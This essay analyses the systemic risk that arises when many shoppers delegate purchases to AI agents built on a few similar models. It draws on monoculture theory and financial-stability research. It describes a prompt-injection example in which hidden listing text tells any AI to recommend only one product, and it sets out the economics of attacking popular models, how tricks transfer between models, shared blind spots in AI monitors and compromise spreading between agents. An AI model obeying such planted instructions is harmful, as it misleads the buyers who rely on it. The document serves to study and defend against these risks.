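# Correlated vulnerabilities when many buyers delegate to a few similar AI models

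## How AI agents buy for people, and what it means for their mistakes to be correlated

A buying agent is an AI system that chooses products for a person or firm and may also pay for them. Current buying agents combine a large language model (LLM), an AI model trained on large amounts of text, with a web browser, a shop's product data or a payment service. Delegation means letting the agent choose the product, whether or not a person gives final approval.

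A few companies supply the models behind most of these agents, so a product page that misleads one agent may mislead every other agent on the same model in the same week. A weakness that many agents share is called a correlated vulnerability. It arises from a monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same system or very similar ones. How bad the problem is depends on where in a purchase an agent can go wrong, how many people actually let agents buy for them, and the basic statistics of correlated errors.

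### One purchase, step by step

A buyer might ask an agent for waterproof ski gloves under $80, delivered by Friday. The request leaves a lot unsaid, such as whether a slightly more expensive pair with much better reviews would do, and the model fills in the rest. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, a survey written for economists, Hadfield and Koh (2025) compare such requests to contracts, because nobody can write down in advance what they would want in every case. There is therefore some gap between the buyer's wishes and the agent's choice from the start. Outsiders have little access to the request, but they do have some. For example, *Introducing Muse*, Meta's September 2026 announcement of its personal agent, describes Muse turning a recipe video that someone saved on Instagram into a grocery list, which means that whoever made the video helped write the request.

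The agent then searches for products using a search engine, a shop's own search box or a catalogue meant for machines. One such catalogue is the Shopify Catalog, a database of products from stores on the e-commerce platform Shopify, which merchants join so that their goods appear in AI chat services, according to Digiday's *Walmart says 'open partnerships' are central to its AI strategy*. The search might return about twenty gloves out of thousands. Sellers can influence which twenty by paying for placement or by writing pages that rank well, and the platform decides the order. The order matters more than it should if the model has a position bias, which means it tends to choose an item because of where it appears in a list or on a page.

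Then the agent reads the listings and reviews. This step gives outsiders their most direct access to the model, because text written by sellers and reviewers enters the same input as the buyer's request. Walmart, for example, says its shopping assistant, Sparky, combines reviews and product data into an answer. A seller can exaggerate or buy fake reviews, as sellers have long done to people. A seller can also try prompt injection, which means placing text where an agent will read it and wording it so that the agent takes it as an instruction. This can work because an LLM has no fully reliable way to tell the buyer's instructions from a stranger's. For example, a listing might include a line in white letters on a white background, invisible to a person, that tells any AI system to recommend only these gloves.

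The choice happens inside the model, away from sellers but not from the company that runs the agent. LaMontagne's *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets* describes a distinction MIT researchers draw between "bowling-shoe" agents, which a shopping platform lends to customers the way a bowling alley rents out shoes, and agents that customers bring themselves. A lent agent may never mention a competitor's gloves, even if they fit the request better, and most customers would still find the agent helpful.

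The last step is payment. Muse can pay through Link, a payment service that generates a single-use card number, so the agent never handles the real card details. Walmart's arrangements for outside agents also hide card numbers from them, as Rijo reported in *Walmart lets AI agents buy within customer-set limits* (2026). These measures protect the card details, but an agent fooled by a listing will still buy the wrong gloves. They don't eliminate fraud either. Kahn (2026) reported in *AI shopping agents are coming. No one is ready for them* that Norman Menz, who runs the cybersecurity company Flare, said on a conference panel that he expects criminals both to hijack people's agents and to set up their own under stolen identities.

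How much harm a fooled agent does depends on who makes the final decision. If the agent only gives advice, the person still visits the shop, looks at the product and pays. If the agent fills the basket and the person approves it, the person can catch a mistake, but only by checking something other than the agent's summary, since a summary based on a false listing repeats the falsehood. In a fully delegated purchase, the agent chooses and pays under a standing permission, and the person may not check anything until they open the parcel. Commercial products often don't fit neatly into one of these categories. Digiday notes, for example, that Amazon's Auto Buy purchases an item automatically when its price drops. It automates payment more than the choice among products, so it carries little of the risk discussed here.

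### How far delegation has gone by December 2026

The technology for full delegation exists, and retailers are deciding whether to allow it. In January 2025 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released Operator, an agent that uses a web browser by typing, clicking and scrolling. OpenAI also introduced Instant Checkout, which let users complete a purchase without leaving the chat, but later moved away from it. Melissa Bridgeford, whose company Wizard Commerce makes shopping agents, told the panel that Kahn covered in June 2026 that OpenAI had handled the feature badly; early retail partners such as Walmart left after OpenAI changed its approach. Another panellist, Matt Maher of the research firm M7 Innovations, said that customers still could not easily get an agent to complete a purchase, because of security checks, missing standards and retailers' blocks.

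Three months later the large companies tried again. Meta launched Muse in the United States on September 8, 2026. It runs on the company's Muse Spark model, opens a browser and fills in forms. Meta says it checks with the person before making a purchase, which places it among agents whose choices the buyer approves. OpenAI released its personal agents, called Dots, to customers on expensive plans the same month and to subscribers paying $20 a month on December 2, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026). Dots can browse the web and make purchases through accounts the user connects.

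Amazon blocked Muse twelve days after its launch. Users who tried to shop there saw a notice that "continued access by an unauthorised AI agent violates Amazon's Conditions of Use" (The News International, *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI agent from checkouts*, 2026). Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself while browsing and seemed to capture customers' login details, whereas Meta maintains that Muse can use stored passwords without seeing them. Amazon probably has other motives besides security. Goswami (2026), in *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents*, points out that a retailer like Amazon earns money from human attention, which it can sell to advertisers and steer towards extra purchases. Amazon has taken the same position in court, and in March 2026 a federal judge in California temporarily barred the AI company Perplexity from using its shopping agent on the site,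 LaMontagne reports.

Other companies give agents different amounts of access. Shopify welcomed Muse. The shopping channel QVC lets agents complete purchases, while the fashion group Tapestry sells through Google's AI tools but keeps agents away from its own checkout, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026). On October 21 Walmart announced that it would admit outside agents. Each agent would have its own profile in the customer's account, and the customer would set its spending limit, such as $50 or $100. The scheme also includes purchase approvals, as Sunil reported in *Walmart lets AI agents shop for customers* (2026). Agents would connect through a dedicated system, the Walmart Agent Gateway, which was to begin as a trial for companies and developers. Walmart says it built the gateway because its ordinary website can be slow and error-prone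 for agents, according to EconoTimes' *Walmart Prepares AI Shopping Gateway With Customer Purchase Controls* (2026).

The usage figures are large, but most of them don't measure purchases made by agents. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in October that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up Muse accounts within a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). That figure doesn't show how many of them used Muse to buy anything. PYMNTS reports that about 61 million US consumers start their shopping research with AI, but that figure counts people who get advice from AI, whether or not it buys for them. It also reports that 59.7% of the most recent AI-assisted purchases were completed on Amazon's website. Amazon keeps outside agents out, so the shoppers themselves or Amazon's own tools presumably completed most of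 those. Amazon says that customers who use its chatbot Rufus are 60% more likely to finish a purchase, but people who already plan to buy may be more likely to use Rufus.

Surveys help even less. In two YouGov polls, apparently from 2025, that EMARKETER cites, 42% of US adults were at least somewhat likely to let an agent buy for them if it could guarantee the best price, which no agent can do, and 54% saw no need for AI shopping assistants. International Business Times' *How America's Biggest Retailers Are Handling AI Agents* (2026) observed on December 3 that neither Amazon's approach nor Walmart's had yet shown that shoppers are ready to let an agent pay. None of these figures measures the number of fully delegated purchases, which may well be small. The same article cites a McKinsey estimate that agents could orchestrate $900 billion to $1 trillion of US retail revenue by 2030. The estimate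 is a forecast and "orchestrate" is a broad word, but it indicates the scale at which correlated mistakes would start to matter.

### What the agents have in common

Anything that moves many agents' decisions together is a common factor. A shared model is the obvious one. There are several more, and two agents can share some of them without sharing the rest:

- The model. Every Muse account runs on Muse Spark, so a quirk of that model is a quirk of millions of agents.
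- Training data and methods. Models from rival companies learn from overlapping collections of text. Developers then adjust them in similar ways, for instance by rewarding answers that human raters score highly.
- Instructions that the vendor writes. Hadfield and Koh note that companies add filters and system prompts, standing instructions that users generally cannot see. A vendor that changes one sentence there changes all its customers' agents overnight.
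- Search results and review sites. Two agents on unrelated models may both rely on the same "best ski gloves" article.
- The shopping platform. It decides which products an agent can find, in what order, with what description. An entrance like Walmart's gateway would give agents from every company the same view of the shelves.

Switching agents may only exchange one common factor for another. Customers who use a platform's own agent share it with everybody else who shops there, while those who bring their own agent share its model and its vendor's instructions with users across the web. Sometimes a single order involves both kinds of agent. PYMNTS reports that when a shopper picks a Walmart product inside Google's Gemini, Walmart's Sparky takes over the basket. A fault in either company's system can then spoil the purchase.

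The kind of mistake the agents share also matters. An agent that takes "water-resistant" to mean waterproof makes an ordinary error, which the next agent may not repeat. A stable bias, such as favouring the first item or the best-known brand, pushes every choice the same way even if nobody exploits it. An exploitable weakness may do no harm for months, until an attacker finds the wording that triggers it and puts that wording on a thousand pages.

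A known and steady bias raises the average number of bad purchases every week, so a retailer or regulator can measure it and correct for it. A dormant weakness makes that number vary widely from week to week. In Hadfield and Koh's benchmark, market prices can reflect what people want even if their agents do so imperfectly, provided that each buyer is too small to move the price and that the agents' mistakes average zero and are independent of each other. Bias violates the zero-average condition, while common factors violate independence.

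### The variance of many correlated errors

Suppose N buyers each use an AI agent, and each buyer's result for a given week is 1 if the agent is fooled and 0 if it is not. The results all have the same variance, σ², which measures how far each typically strays from its average, and every pair of results has the same correlation, ρ (rho). A ρ of 0 means that one agent's failure gives no information about another's, and a ρ of 1 means that the agents all fail together or not at all.

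The share of buyers fooled is the sum of the N numbers divided by N. The variance of a sum is the sum of the individual variances plus the covariance of every ordered pair. There are N variances of σ² each, and N(N−1) ordered pairs, each with a covariance of ρσ². Dividing the sum by N divides its variance by N²:

Var(average) = [Nσ² + N(N−1)ρσ²] / N² = (1−ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The term (1−ρ)σ²/N is the risk specific to each buyer. It shrinks as N grows, which is why an insurer with a million unconnected customers can predict its claims so well. The term ρσ² does not depend on N. It is the non-diversifiable floor, the part of the group's risk that remains however many agents are added, because their errors are correlated. In a real market, some pairs of agents are more alike than others, but the formula still holds if ρ is the average correlation over all pairs and every buyer has the same variance.

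Now let a million buyers each have a 2% chance of being fooled. (The 2% is purely illustrative; tests of how often agents buy the wrong thing are a separate matter.) The expected number of victims is 20,000, whatever ρ is. For a chance p of being fooled, σ² is p(1−p), here 0.0196, and the formula gives the spread around those 20,000:

| Correlation ρ | Expected victims | Standard deviation | Independent buyers with the same relative spread |
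|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20,000 | 140 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.0001 | 20,000 | 1,400 | about 9,900 |
| 0.01 | 20,000 | 14,000 | about 100 |
| 0.1 | 20,000 | 44,000 | about 10 |
| 1 | 20,000 | 140,000 | 1 |

If a million buyers each have a 2% chance of being fooled and their errors are independent, the number fooled will almost always fall within a few hundred of 20,000. If the correlation ρ between their errors is 0.1, the fraction fooled is as unpredictable as it would be with only ten independent buyers. Even a correlation of 0.0001, which no survey of a few hundred purchases could detect, makes the spread in the number fooled ten times as wide as it would be with independent errors. If the errors are perfectly correlated, there is a 98% chance that nobody is fooled and a 2% chance that all million buyers are.

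The standard deviation doesn't show how bad the worst weeks are. At ρ = 0.1 it is more than twice the average, and since the number of victims can't fall below zero, the results can't follow a bell curve centered on 20,000. Very different distributions can have the same average and the same ρ. In one, there is a 17% chance that about 118,000 buyers are fooled and an 83% chance that none are. In another, there is a 99% chance that about 15,600 are fooled and a 1% chance that about 460,000 are. Anyone worried about a disaster therefore needs to know not only the correlation but also how likely a large shared failure is and how many buyers it would fool.

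A handful of models falls between the extremes. Suppose that five equally popular models serve the million buyers, that all agents on the same model fail together, and that the models fail independently. The average correlation is then about 0.2 and the standard deviation about 63,000. A mass failure now happens in nearly 10% of weeks instead of 2%, but it usually affects 200,000 people rather than a million.

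Each individual buyer faces the same 2% risk in every row of the table, and so has no selfish reason to seek out an unusual agent. The spread matters to whoever has to deal with the total. On the panel in June, Ben Leventhal of the restaurant rewards company Blackbird Labs said he expected merchants to bear the risk of fraud for the time being, as they do for most online card payments. A merchant can budget for 20,000 refunds, give or take a few hundred, but a 2% chance of a million refunds in one week is much harder to budget for. Refunds to buyers also do nothing for an honest glove maker whose sales vanish that week. The danger that a market stops working properly, as opposed to one participant losing money, is called systemic risk.

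Correlation by itself widens the spread without changing the average. That holds in the example because the 2% is fixed. A real attacker could also raise the average, because they gain more from a trick that works on a million agents than from one that works on a few.

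## The case that shared models create a shared weakness

Computer security specialists made this case about operating systems more than twenty years before people began using AI agents to shop. In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) argued that it was dangerous for nearly all the world's desktop computers to run one company's software, because an attacker who found one flaw in Windows could use it almost anywhere. They cited one estimate that Microsoft Windows made up 94% of US consumer sales in 2002 and another that put its market share above 97%.

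Their main evidence was two recent worms, programs that copy themselves from one computer to the next. Nimda and Slammer spread quickly because they "did not have to guess much about the target computers". Nimda could enter a computer through any of five flaws. Slammer used a flaw that Microsoft had fixed six months earlier, but many users had never installed the fix.

Geer and colleagues also distinguished between spares and variety. A backup generator protects against random breakdowns because it is unlikely to fail on the same day as the main one, but extra computers with the same flaw do not protect against an attack that can reach all of them. Similarly, if a buyer asks a second agent on the same model to check the first one's choice, the second agent may catch a random slip but will probably be misled by the same false listing. As a remedy, Geer and colleagues proposed that no operating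 system should run on more than half the computers in a government or a critical industry.

The paper was controversial. A trade association that had warned about Microsoft during the antitrust case published it, and Geer lost a job as a technology executive afterwards, according to CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006). Two years later, in *monoculture on the back of the envelope*, Geer saw no rush to diversify. Geer thought the only options were to embrace monoculture, because identical machines make it easier to manage risk consistently, or to run from it to survive. Geer felt vindicated when Microsoft announced in March 2006 that Windows Vista would scramble parts of its code, so that copies would differ in ways that matter to an attacker.

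The shared flaw in the Windows analogy carries over directly to shopping, but the spread of infection from one computer to another does not. Geer calculated that if each of a company's 5,000 computers has a 1-in-7,200 chance of infection, more likely than not at least one will be infected, and it can then infect the rest. If 5,000 buying agents each had the same chance of being fooled but couldn't infect each other, the expected damage would be less than one bad purchase. To fool many agents, an attacker has to put the misleading text in front of each of them. That may not be very hard, since a single listing near the top of a shop's search results reaches every agent that searches for ski gloves.

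### How a better shared ranking can make everyone worse off

Monoculture can do harm even if nobody attacks it. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves this for two firms that each hire one person from the same pool of candidates. The firms hire in a random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. Each firm can use either its own private ranking, which is independent of the other firm's and equally accurate, or a more accurate algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking.

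Their result needs two conditions:

- **A preference for the first position.** Draw two independent rankings of equal accuracy, π and σ, and look only at the cases where their top candidates differ. On average, π's top candidate must be better than π's second: E[π₁ − π₂ | π₁ ≠ σ₁] > 0. This is the same as requiring that the firm hiring second would rather use a fresh ranking than reuse its rival's, if both are equally accurate. A firm that reuses the list always gets the second name on it, while a firm with a fresh ranking often gets its own first choice.
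- **A preference for weaker competition.** The firm hiring second must do better, on average, if the firm ahead of it used a less accurate ranking. This is usually true because a less accurate rival more often leaves the best candidate behind.

Under these conditions, however accurate the private rankings are, there is some more accurate shared ranking that each firm will adopt whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither adopted it. The proof starts with one firm already using the shared algorithm. At some level of accuracy, the other firm is indifferent between adopting the algorithm and keeping its private ranking. Adopting it then gives the second firm the same result as using a private ranking against a rival that has the algorithm. That result is worse than what both firms had before the algorithm existed, when each faced a rival with only a less accurate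 private ranking. If the algorithm becomes very slightly more accurate, both firms strictly prefer to adopt it, but both are still worse off than before. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road slows down everyone's journey.

A small example helps (the numbers are not theirs, but the ranking model is one they use). Three candidates are worth 3, 2 and 1. In the Mallows model, each pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a ranking less likely by a fixed factor. Let that factor be 2 for private rankings and 2.2 for the shared one. A private ranking then puts the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the shared ranking does so 60% of the time. Averaged over who goes first, a firm can expect to hire someone worth:

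| | Rival uses a private ranking | Rival uses the shared ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses a private ranking | 2.241 | 2.227 |
| Firm uses the shared ranking | 2.282 | 2.239 |

Each firm gains by switching to the shared ranking, whatever its rival does. So both switch, and each ends up with 2.239 instead of 2.241. The loss comes from good candidates whom the shared ranking happens to put last. Both firms overlook the best candidate 12.4% of the time with the shared ranking, compared with 11.6% with private rankings, because that candidate no longer gets a second, independent evaluation.

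This loss is only about 0.1%, and it occurs within a narrow range. If the private factor is 2, the shared factor must be between roughly 2.14 and 2.22. Below that range, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm prefers not to use it. Above it, the algorithm is so much better that sharing it helps both firms. Kleinberg and Raghavan give an example with a loss of about 4%, and another with three firms in which each gets 0.551 instead of 0.552. They can also construct cases where the total value of the hires turns negative, since a bad hire may cost more than they contribute. Later researchers have put limits on how large the loss can be.

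The conditions can also fail. They always hold in the Mallows model, and they hold for three candidates if the errors in judging them follow a normal or a Laplace distribution. But in Plackett–Luce, another standard model, a firm hiring second does equally well with a shared or an independent ranking of the same accuracy, so monoculture has no effect. With Laplace errors and 15 candidates, the firm can do better by sharing. The theorem therefore shows that a more accurate shared system can lower the average quality of decisions, but whether it does in a given market depends on how the errors are distributed.

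A more basic problem with applying the theorem to most shopping is that it assumes one firm's hire is unavailable to the other, while a shop that sells one pair of gloves usually has another. If the three candidates are products that never run out, each buyer gets the top item on its list. Sharing a ranking then raises the two buyers' average combined value from 4.857 to 4.955, but it still makes bad outcomes coincide more often. Although each buyer's chance of getting the worst product falls from 14.3% to 12.4%, the chance that both get it rises from 2.0% to 12.4%.

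So the average loss could matter for rental flats, used cars or the last hotel rooms in town, where one agent's purchase takes something away from another, but it has little bearing on gloves, toasters or printer paper. For those goods, the case against shared models has to depend on the size of shared failures and on attackers who try to cause them.

### What a trick is worth to an attacker

An attacker can choose which model to study, and has good reason to choose a popular one. Suppose that finding a trick that works on a particular model costs $50,000. The product category has 10 million delegated purchases during the period in which the trick keeps working. The trick succeeds on 10% of the purchases that the targeted model makes, and each success earns the attacker $2. (All of these numbers are invented for illustration.) If the model handles a share *s* of the purchases, the attacker's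 profit is:

10,000,000 × *s* × 10% × $2 − $50,000 = $2,000,000 × *s* − $50,000

The attack pays once *s* is more than 2.5%.

| Model's share of purchases | Purchases the trick affects | Income | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | $20,000 | −$30,000 |
| 2.5% | 25,000 | $50,000 | $0 |
| 20% | 200,000 | $400,000 | $350,000 |
| 50% | 500,000 | $1,000,000 | $950,000 |

A shared model can raise the average number of bad purchases, as well as the spread around it, because it can make attacks profitable. If fifty unrelated models each handled 2% of purchases, a profit-seeking attacker would have no reason to attack any of them. If half the buyers used one model, the attacker would make almost a million dollars. The 50% limit that Geer and colleagues proposed for operating systems would not deter this attacker, who would stop only if every model handled less than 2.5% of purchases.

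Tricks can also work on models they weren't designed for. This is called transfer, and it undermines even that protection. In the example of fifty models with 2% of purchases each, the trick fools the targeted model in 20,000 purchases, 5,000 short of breaking even. The other models make 9.8 million purchases, so the attacker can break even if the trick works on only about one in 2,000 of those. Having many brands of agent is therefore a weak defence unless tricks almost never transfer, and researchers can measure how often they do.

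The break-even share also depends on how quickly someone stops the trick. If the model's vendor repairs the flaw after a tenth of the purchases, the share rises from 2.5% to 25%. The $50,000 is a fixed cost only if the attacker can spread the trick cheaply. Costs rise with sales if the seller has to create thousands of listings, pay to have each one ranked highly, and replace those that the platform removes.

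A buyer who switches to the most popular agent makes its model a slightly more attractive target for attackers, which raises the risk for everyone else who uses that model. But a single buyer has a negligible effect on an attacker's decision, so the buyer will switch if the popular agent is a little better or cheaper.

### The argument from financial stability

Researchers who study financial crises have similar worries about AI. Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025) list five features of AI that bear on systemic risk in finance: model uniformity, concentration, monitoring challenges, excessive trust and speed. The most detailed mathematical analysis is *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026), by Nagaraj and Lee, two economists at the US Federal Reserve. It analyses groups of agents that take actions such as making payments, trading or changing software. The paper is preliminary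 and gives their own views, not the Federal Reserve's.

They start with the non-diversifiable floor. The variance formula measures this floor by the spread of outcomes, whereas Nagaraj and Lee use expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst few percent of cases. Each agent's loss has a part of its own, averaging μ, and a part that comes from a common shock. The shock hits with probability p and costs M per agent. As the number of agents grows, the expected shortfall of the loss per agent approaches:

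M × p / (1 − τ) + μ

Here 1 − τ is the fraction of cases that count as the worst, and the probability of the shock, p, must not exceed it. In the paper's example, M is 1, p is 3%, μ is 0.15 and the worst 5% of cases count. The shock accounts for three fifths of those cases, so the expected shortfall is at least 0.6 + 0.15 = 0.75, though the average loss is only 0.18. A simulation with 2,048 agents gave an expected shortfall of 0.752. Without the common shock, it would fall towards 0.15 as agents were added.

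The same problem affects AI systems that monitor other AI systems. If many monitors run on one model and share a blind spot, adding more of them doesn't remove it. A retailer that uses a popular model to screen listings for tricks aimed at that same model may therefore miss them.

#### Contagion between agents

Nagaraj and Lee then let compromised agents compromise others, as in the Windows case but not in ordinary shopping. The outcome depends on the branching ratio, β, which is the average number of further agents that each compromised agent would reach. An outbreak dies out after a few agents if β is below 1, but if β is above 1 it can reach a fixed fraction S of the group, whatever the group's size, where S solves S = 1 − e^(−βS). At β = 2, S is about 80%. Splitting the agents into isolated blocks limits the damage from any one starting point, but an attacker who can start in every block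 at once still reaches the full 80%.

Agents can pass on a compromise through shared passwords or tools, and they can also persuade each other. In one of the paper's examples, technical links alone give a branching ratio of 0.8, which is safe because it is below 1. Persuasion adds 0.4, and the total of 1.2 lets an outbreak reach 31% of the agents. Adding the two numbers assumes that an agent that was only persuaded can also spread the technical compromise. If it can only pass on the persuasion, the larger of the two numbers determines whether an outbreak can take off, and this group stays safe.

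Most buying agents probably have a branching ratio far below 1 today, because they mainly read pages written by sellers and reviewers and rarely each other's output. The ratio could rise if agents start to post reviews, negotiate with sellers' agents or routinely pass shopping baskets to each other, as Google's Gemini already does with Walmart's Sparky.

Running different models might not be enough to prevent correlated failures either. Nagaraj and Lee consider agents that share no model, prompt or tool, but whose losses depend partly on what the others are doing. If each agent's loss is a baseline μ plus a fraction λ of the group's average loss, the average settles at μ / (1 − λ). With μ at 0.15, raising λ from 0.1 in calm conditions to 0.6 under stress increases the average loss from 0.167 to 0.375. Every agent's loss rises at once, even though the agents share only a tendency to follow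 each other. Shopping agents might behave this way if they relied more heavily on bestseller lists when product information was unreliable. Nagaraj and Lee describe the crucial assumption, that agents defer to each other more under stress, as an untested conjecture.

#### A prize that grows with the number of agents

The break-even calculation for the glove trick is a special case of a more general result in the paper. An attacker chooses between the system that all the agents share and a single isolated target. Hitting the shared system harms every agent, so the prize grows with the number of agents, while the cost of the attack stays the same. The shared system becomes the better target once the number of agents exceeds:

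K* = (C + P − c + v) / m

C is the cost of attacking the shared system, P is the expected penalty for getting caught, c and v are the cost and value of attacking the isolated target, and m is the gain per agent. In the glove example, C is $50,000, m is $0.20 per purchase (10% of $2), and the other terms are zero. The threshold K* is therefore 250,000 purchases, or 2.5% of the category's 10 million. Enforcement that added an expected penalty of $450,000 would raise the threshold to 2.5 million purchases, or 25% of the category.

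Attackers may also try harder as the prize grows. If they do, adding agents lowers the floor. In the paper's illustration, the expected shortfall per agent rises from 0.16 with one agent to its maximum of 1.15 with a hundred. With a fixed probability of attack, it would stay at 0.75 for any large group.

Nagaraj and Lee argue that the long record of mostly small attacks on shared systems offers little reassurance about a rarer attacker who wants to cause as much disruption as possible and doesn't care much about the cost. They point out that most recorded attacks come from criminals who want money and prefer poorly defended targets. This is a good point about payment systems. It seems weaker for consumer shopping, where it is harder to see who would spend a fortune to send people the wrong products. A more plausible attacker is a seller who wants market share and does care about costs.

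The prize result depends on the cost of an attack staying fixed as the number of agents grows. But popular models bring in more revenue, and their vendors can spend some of it on security. If that spending made attacks more expensive in proportion to the number of users, popularity would no longer attract attackers. The paper allows for stronger defences, which raise K*, but doesn't make their strength depend on the number of agents. The most important open question for this part of the argument is probably how fast security improves with scale.

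#### Who pays for prevention

Even if protection is worthwhile overall, firms may not buy enough of it. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, a compromise at one firm can spread to others through a network. Each firm pays to prevent the losses that would eventually come back to it, and ignores the losses it would pass on. If two firms are linked in both directions with a contagion strength of one half, each buys only two thirds of the protection that would be best for the pair. The shortfall is larger for firms that can spread harm to more firms.

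In the model, each firm's best choice is the same whatever its neighbours do, so even if the firms agreed on a better plan, each would gain by spending less than it had promised. The solutions are to cut the links between firms or to require a minimum level of protection. For buying agents, the neglected losses might include the honest glove maker's lost sales. The AI model's vendor has no contract with that glove maker and may never hear about those lost sales.

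The paper's strongest conclusion, that only prevention can reduce the shared risk, applies to harm that nobody can undo. Nagaraj and Lee accept that monitoring and reversing actions work well for reversible harm. Much of consumer shopping falls outside the worst case because a buyer can usually return the wrong gloves, though money sent to a seller who has vanished is harder to recover.

None of the paper's numbers come from a real market. Nagaraj and Lee chose them to illustrate the mathematics, and they say estimating the real values is the main unsolved problem. The contagion threshold assumes links placed at random, and the floor assumes a shock that reaches all the exposed agents together. The probability and reach of such a shock are in dispute for shopping models. A trick that works on 10% of a model's purchases in one product category is a much smaller shock than a worm that can enter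 nearly every computer.

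## The case that similar agents are harmless or easier to protect

A sceptic can accept that similar buying agents make correlated errors and still doubt that they do much harm. The agents may make the same choices because those choices are good. Theorists have shown that the losses from shared advice have limits, at least when nobody cheats. A company that runs a million identical agents can also fix them all on the same day.

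### Agents that are right will agree

Suppose two shops sell identical ski gloves with the same delivery date, one for $60 and the other for $75. Every competent agent should buy the $60 pair. If a million agents do that, they all make the same correct choice. The more expensive shop loses sales and has a reason to cut its price. It could keep its price high more easily if its customers were people, many of whom would never see the cheaper offer. A seller whose gloves leak will also lose customers faster if agents reliably notice the complaints in the reviews.

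So agreement alone is not evidence of a shared flaw. The ρ in the variance formula is the correlation between agents' mistakes, and two agents can agree most of the time even if their mistakes are uncorrelated. Suppose a shop stocks 20 pairs of gloves, one of which best matches a request. If each agent finds that pair 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, they choose the same pair on 81% of requests.

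The trouble is that two worse agents with a common weakness can agree just as often. (The figures in the right-hand column are invented.)

| | Accurate agents, independent mistakes | Less accurate agents, shared weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent's accuracy | 90% | 70% |
| Both choose the best pair | 81% | 65% |
| Both choose the same wrong pair | 0.05% | 16% |
| They choose different pairs | 19% | 19% |

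When one of the accurate agents makes a mistake, the other makes the same mistake about 0.5% of the time. For the agents with a shared weakness, the figure is 53%. Anyone who measures only how often agents agree will miss this difference. They also need to know which gloves were best, which is easy when the gloves differ only in price but hard when the best choice depends on the buyer.

Buyers also want different things, so good agents should often disagree. If agents choose the same bestseller for a skier with cold hands, a child and someone with $30 to spend, they are probably ignoring the requests. Accuracy on ordinary listings is also a poor predictor of how agents behave under attack, because two agents can pass every test and then both fail the first time a listing contains wording that manipulates them.

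### Theory limits the loss from shared advice

Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that firms can end up worse off by adopting a more accurate shared ranking, but they left open how large the loss could be. Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, answered that question. (This is Robert Kleinberg; Jon Kleinberg wrote the earlier paper.)

In their model, any number of firms each hire one candidate. Each candidate has the same non-negative value to every firm, but the firms don't know these values. Each firm picks one source of advice from those available to it, which can include private rankings and rankings shared by many firms. The firms then hire in a random order, as in the earlier model.

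The price of anarchy is the highest total expected value of all hires that firms could achieve by choosing jointly among the available sources, divided by the total in the worst equilibrium. In an equilibrium, no firm can gain by switching source on its own. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this ratio is at most two, however many firms and sources there are.

The proof assumes a condition called stochastic consistency. For any two candidates and any two places in the ranking, with everyone else's place held fixed, the better candidate must be at least as likely to take the higher of the two places as the lower. The Mallows model meets this condition, and so do rankings by score when the errors in the scores are independent draws from the same normal or Laplace distribution.

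The argument itself is short. Fix the order in which the firms hire, and consider the candidates they would hire under the best joint choice. There are two cases:

- **Earlier firms have taken much of the value.** In the equilibrium, some of these candidates are gone before the firm that would have hired them gets its turn. If they account for at least half of the best total, the equilibrium total is at least half as well, because other firms did hire them.
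- **Most of the value is still available.** Each firm could switch to the source it would use under the best joint choice. It would then get the candidate it would have hired there, or someone higher on that list, who is no worse on average because of stochastic consistency. Since no firm gains by switching in an equilibrium, the firms must already be getting at least this much, which is more than half of the best total.

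The loss can approach a factor of two, which isn't small. In the paper's worst case, only two candidates in a huge pool have any value. One shared source always ranks the better of the two first and ranks everyone else at random. A second source places both near the top. If every firm used the second source, the firms would hire both candidates. But each firm prefers the first source because it might get to choose first, and that source's ranking doesn't distinguish the other valuable candidate from the rest of the pool. All the firms share one source in the better outcome too, so the loss here comes from firms choosing selfishly rather than from sharing a source.

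Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that monoculture doesn't seem to pose "a grave risk to the overall welfare" in markets like this, because the possible loss doesn't grow with the number of firms. The theory is even more favourable for gloves and toasters, which don't run out, because the source that is best for each buyer is also best for the group.

#### Who gains when all evaluators agree

*Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) models a job market with more applicants than jobs. All firms would rank applicants the same way if they knew each applicant's true value, but they see only estimates, which are the true values plus random errors. Under monoculture, every firm sees the same estimate of an applicant, while under polyculture each firm's error is independent. Firms make offers to everyone whose estimate is above a cutoff, which settles at the level that just fills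 the jobs. Applicants have their own preferences among the firms and take the offer they like best.

With a shared estimate, an applicant gets an offer from every firm or from none. With 25 independent estimates, an applicant needs only one score above the cutoff to get an offer, so the outcome depends on their highest score. If very large errors are rare enough, the highest score is a much better guide to true value than any single score. Almost everyone gets one very lucky error out of 25, and these errors are all about the same size, so differences between applicants' highest scores mostly reflect differences in true value.

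In one of their settings, true values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, errors are spread evenly from −0.5 to 0.5, and 25 firms have jobs for half of the applicants. Their formulas then give:

| | One shared estimate | 25 independent estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Average value of new employees (best possible: 0.750) | 0.667 | 0.749 |
| New employees who get their first-choice firm | 100% | 29% |
| Chance of a job for an applicant better than 90% of the others | 90% | almost 100% |
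| Chance of a job for an applicant better than 20% of the others | 20% | 0% |

Monoculture hurts firms but benefits applicants on average. The same number of people find jobs either way, and under monoculture everyone who is hired gets their first-choice firm. The applicants who lose out are mainly strong ones who receive an estimate that is too low, so every firm rejects them. Peng and Garg also find that sending more applications helps under polyculture, because each one is another chance of an error in the applicant's favor, but doesn't help under monoculture. Monoculture is therefore fairer to people who can submit only a few applications.

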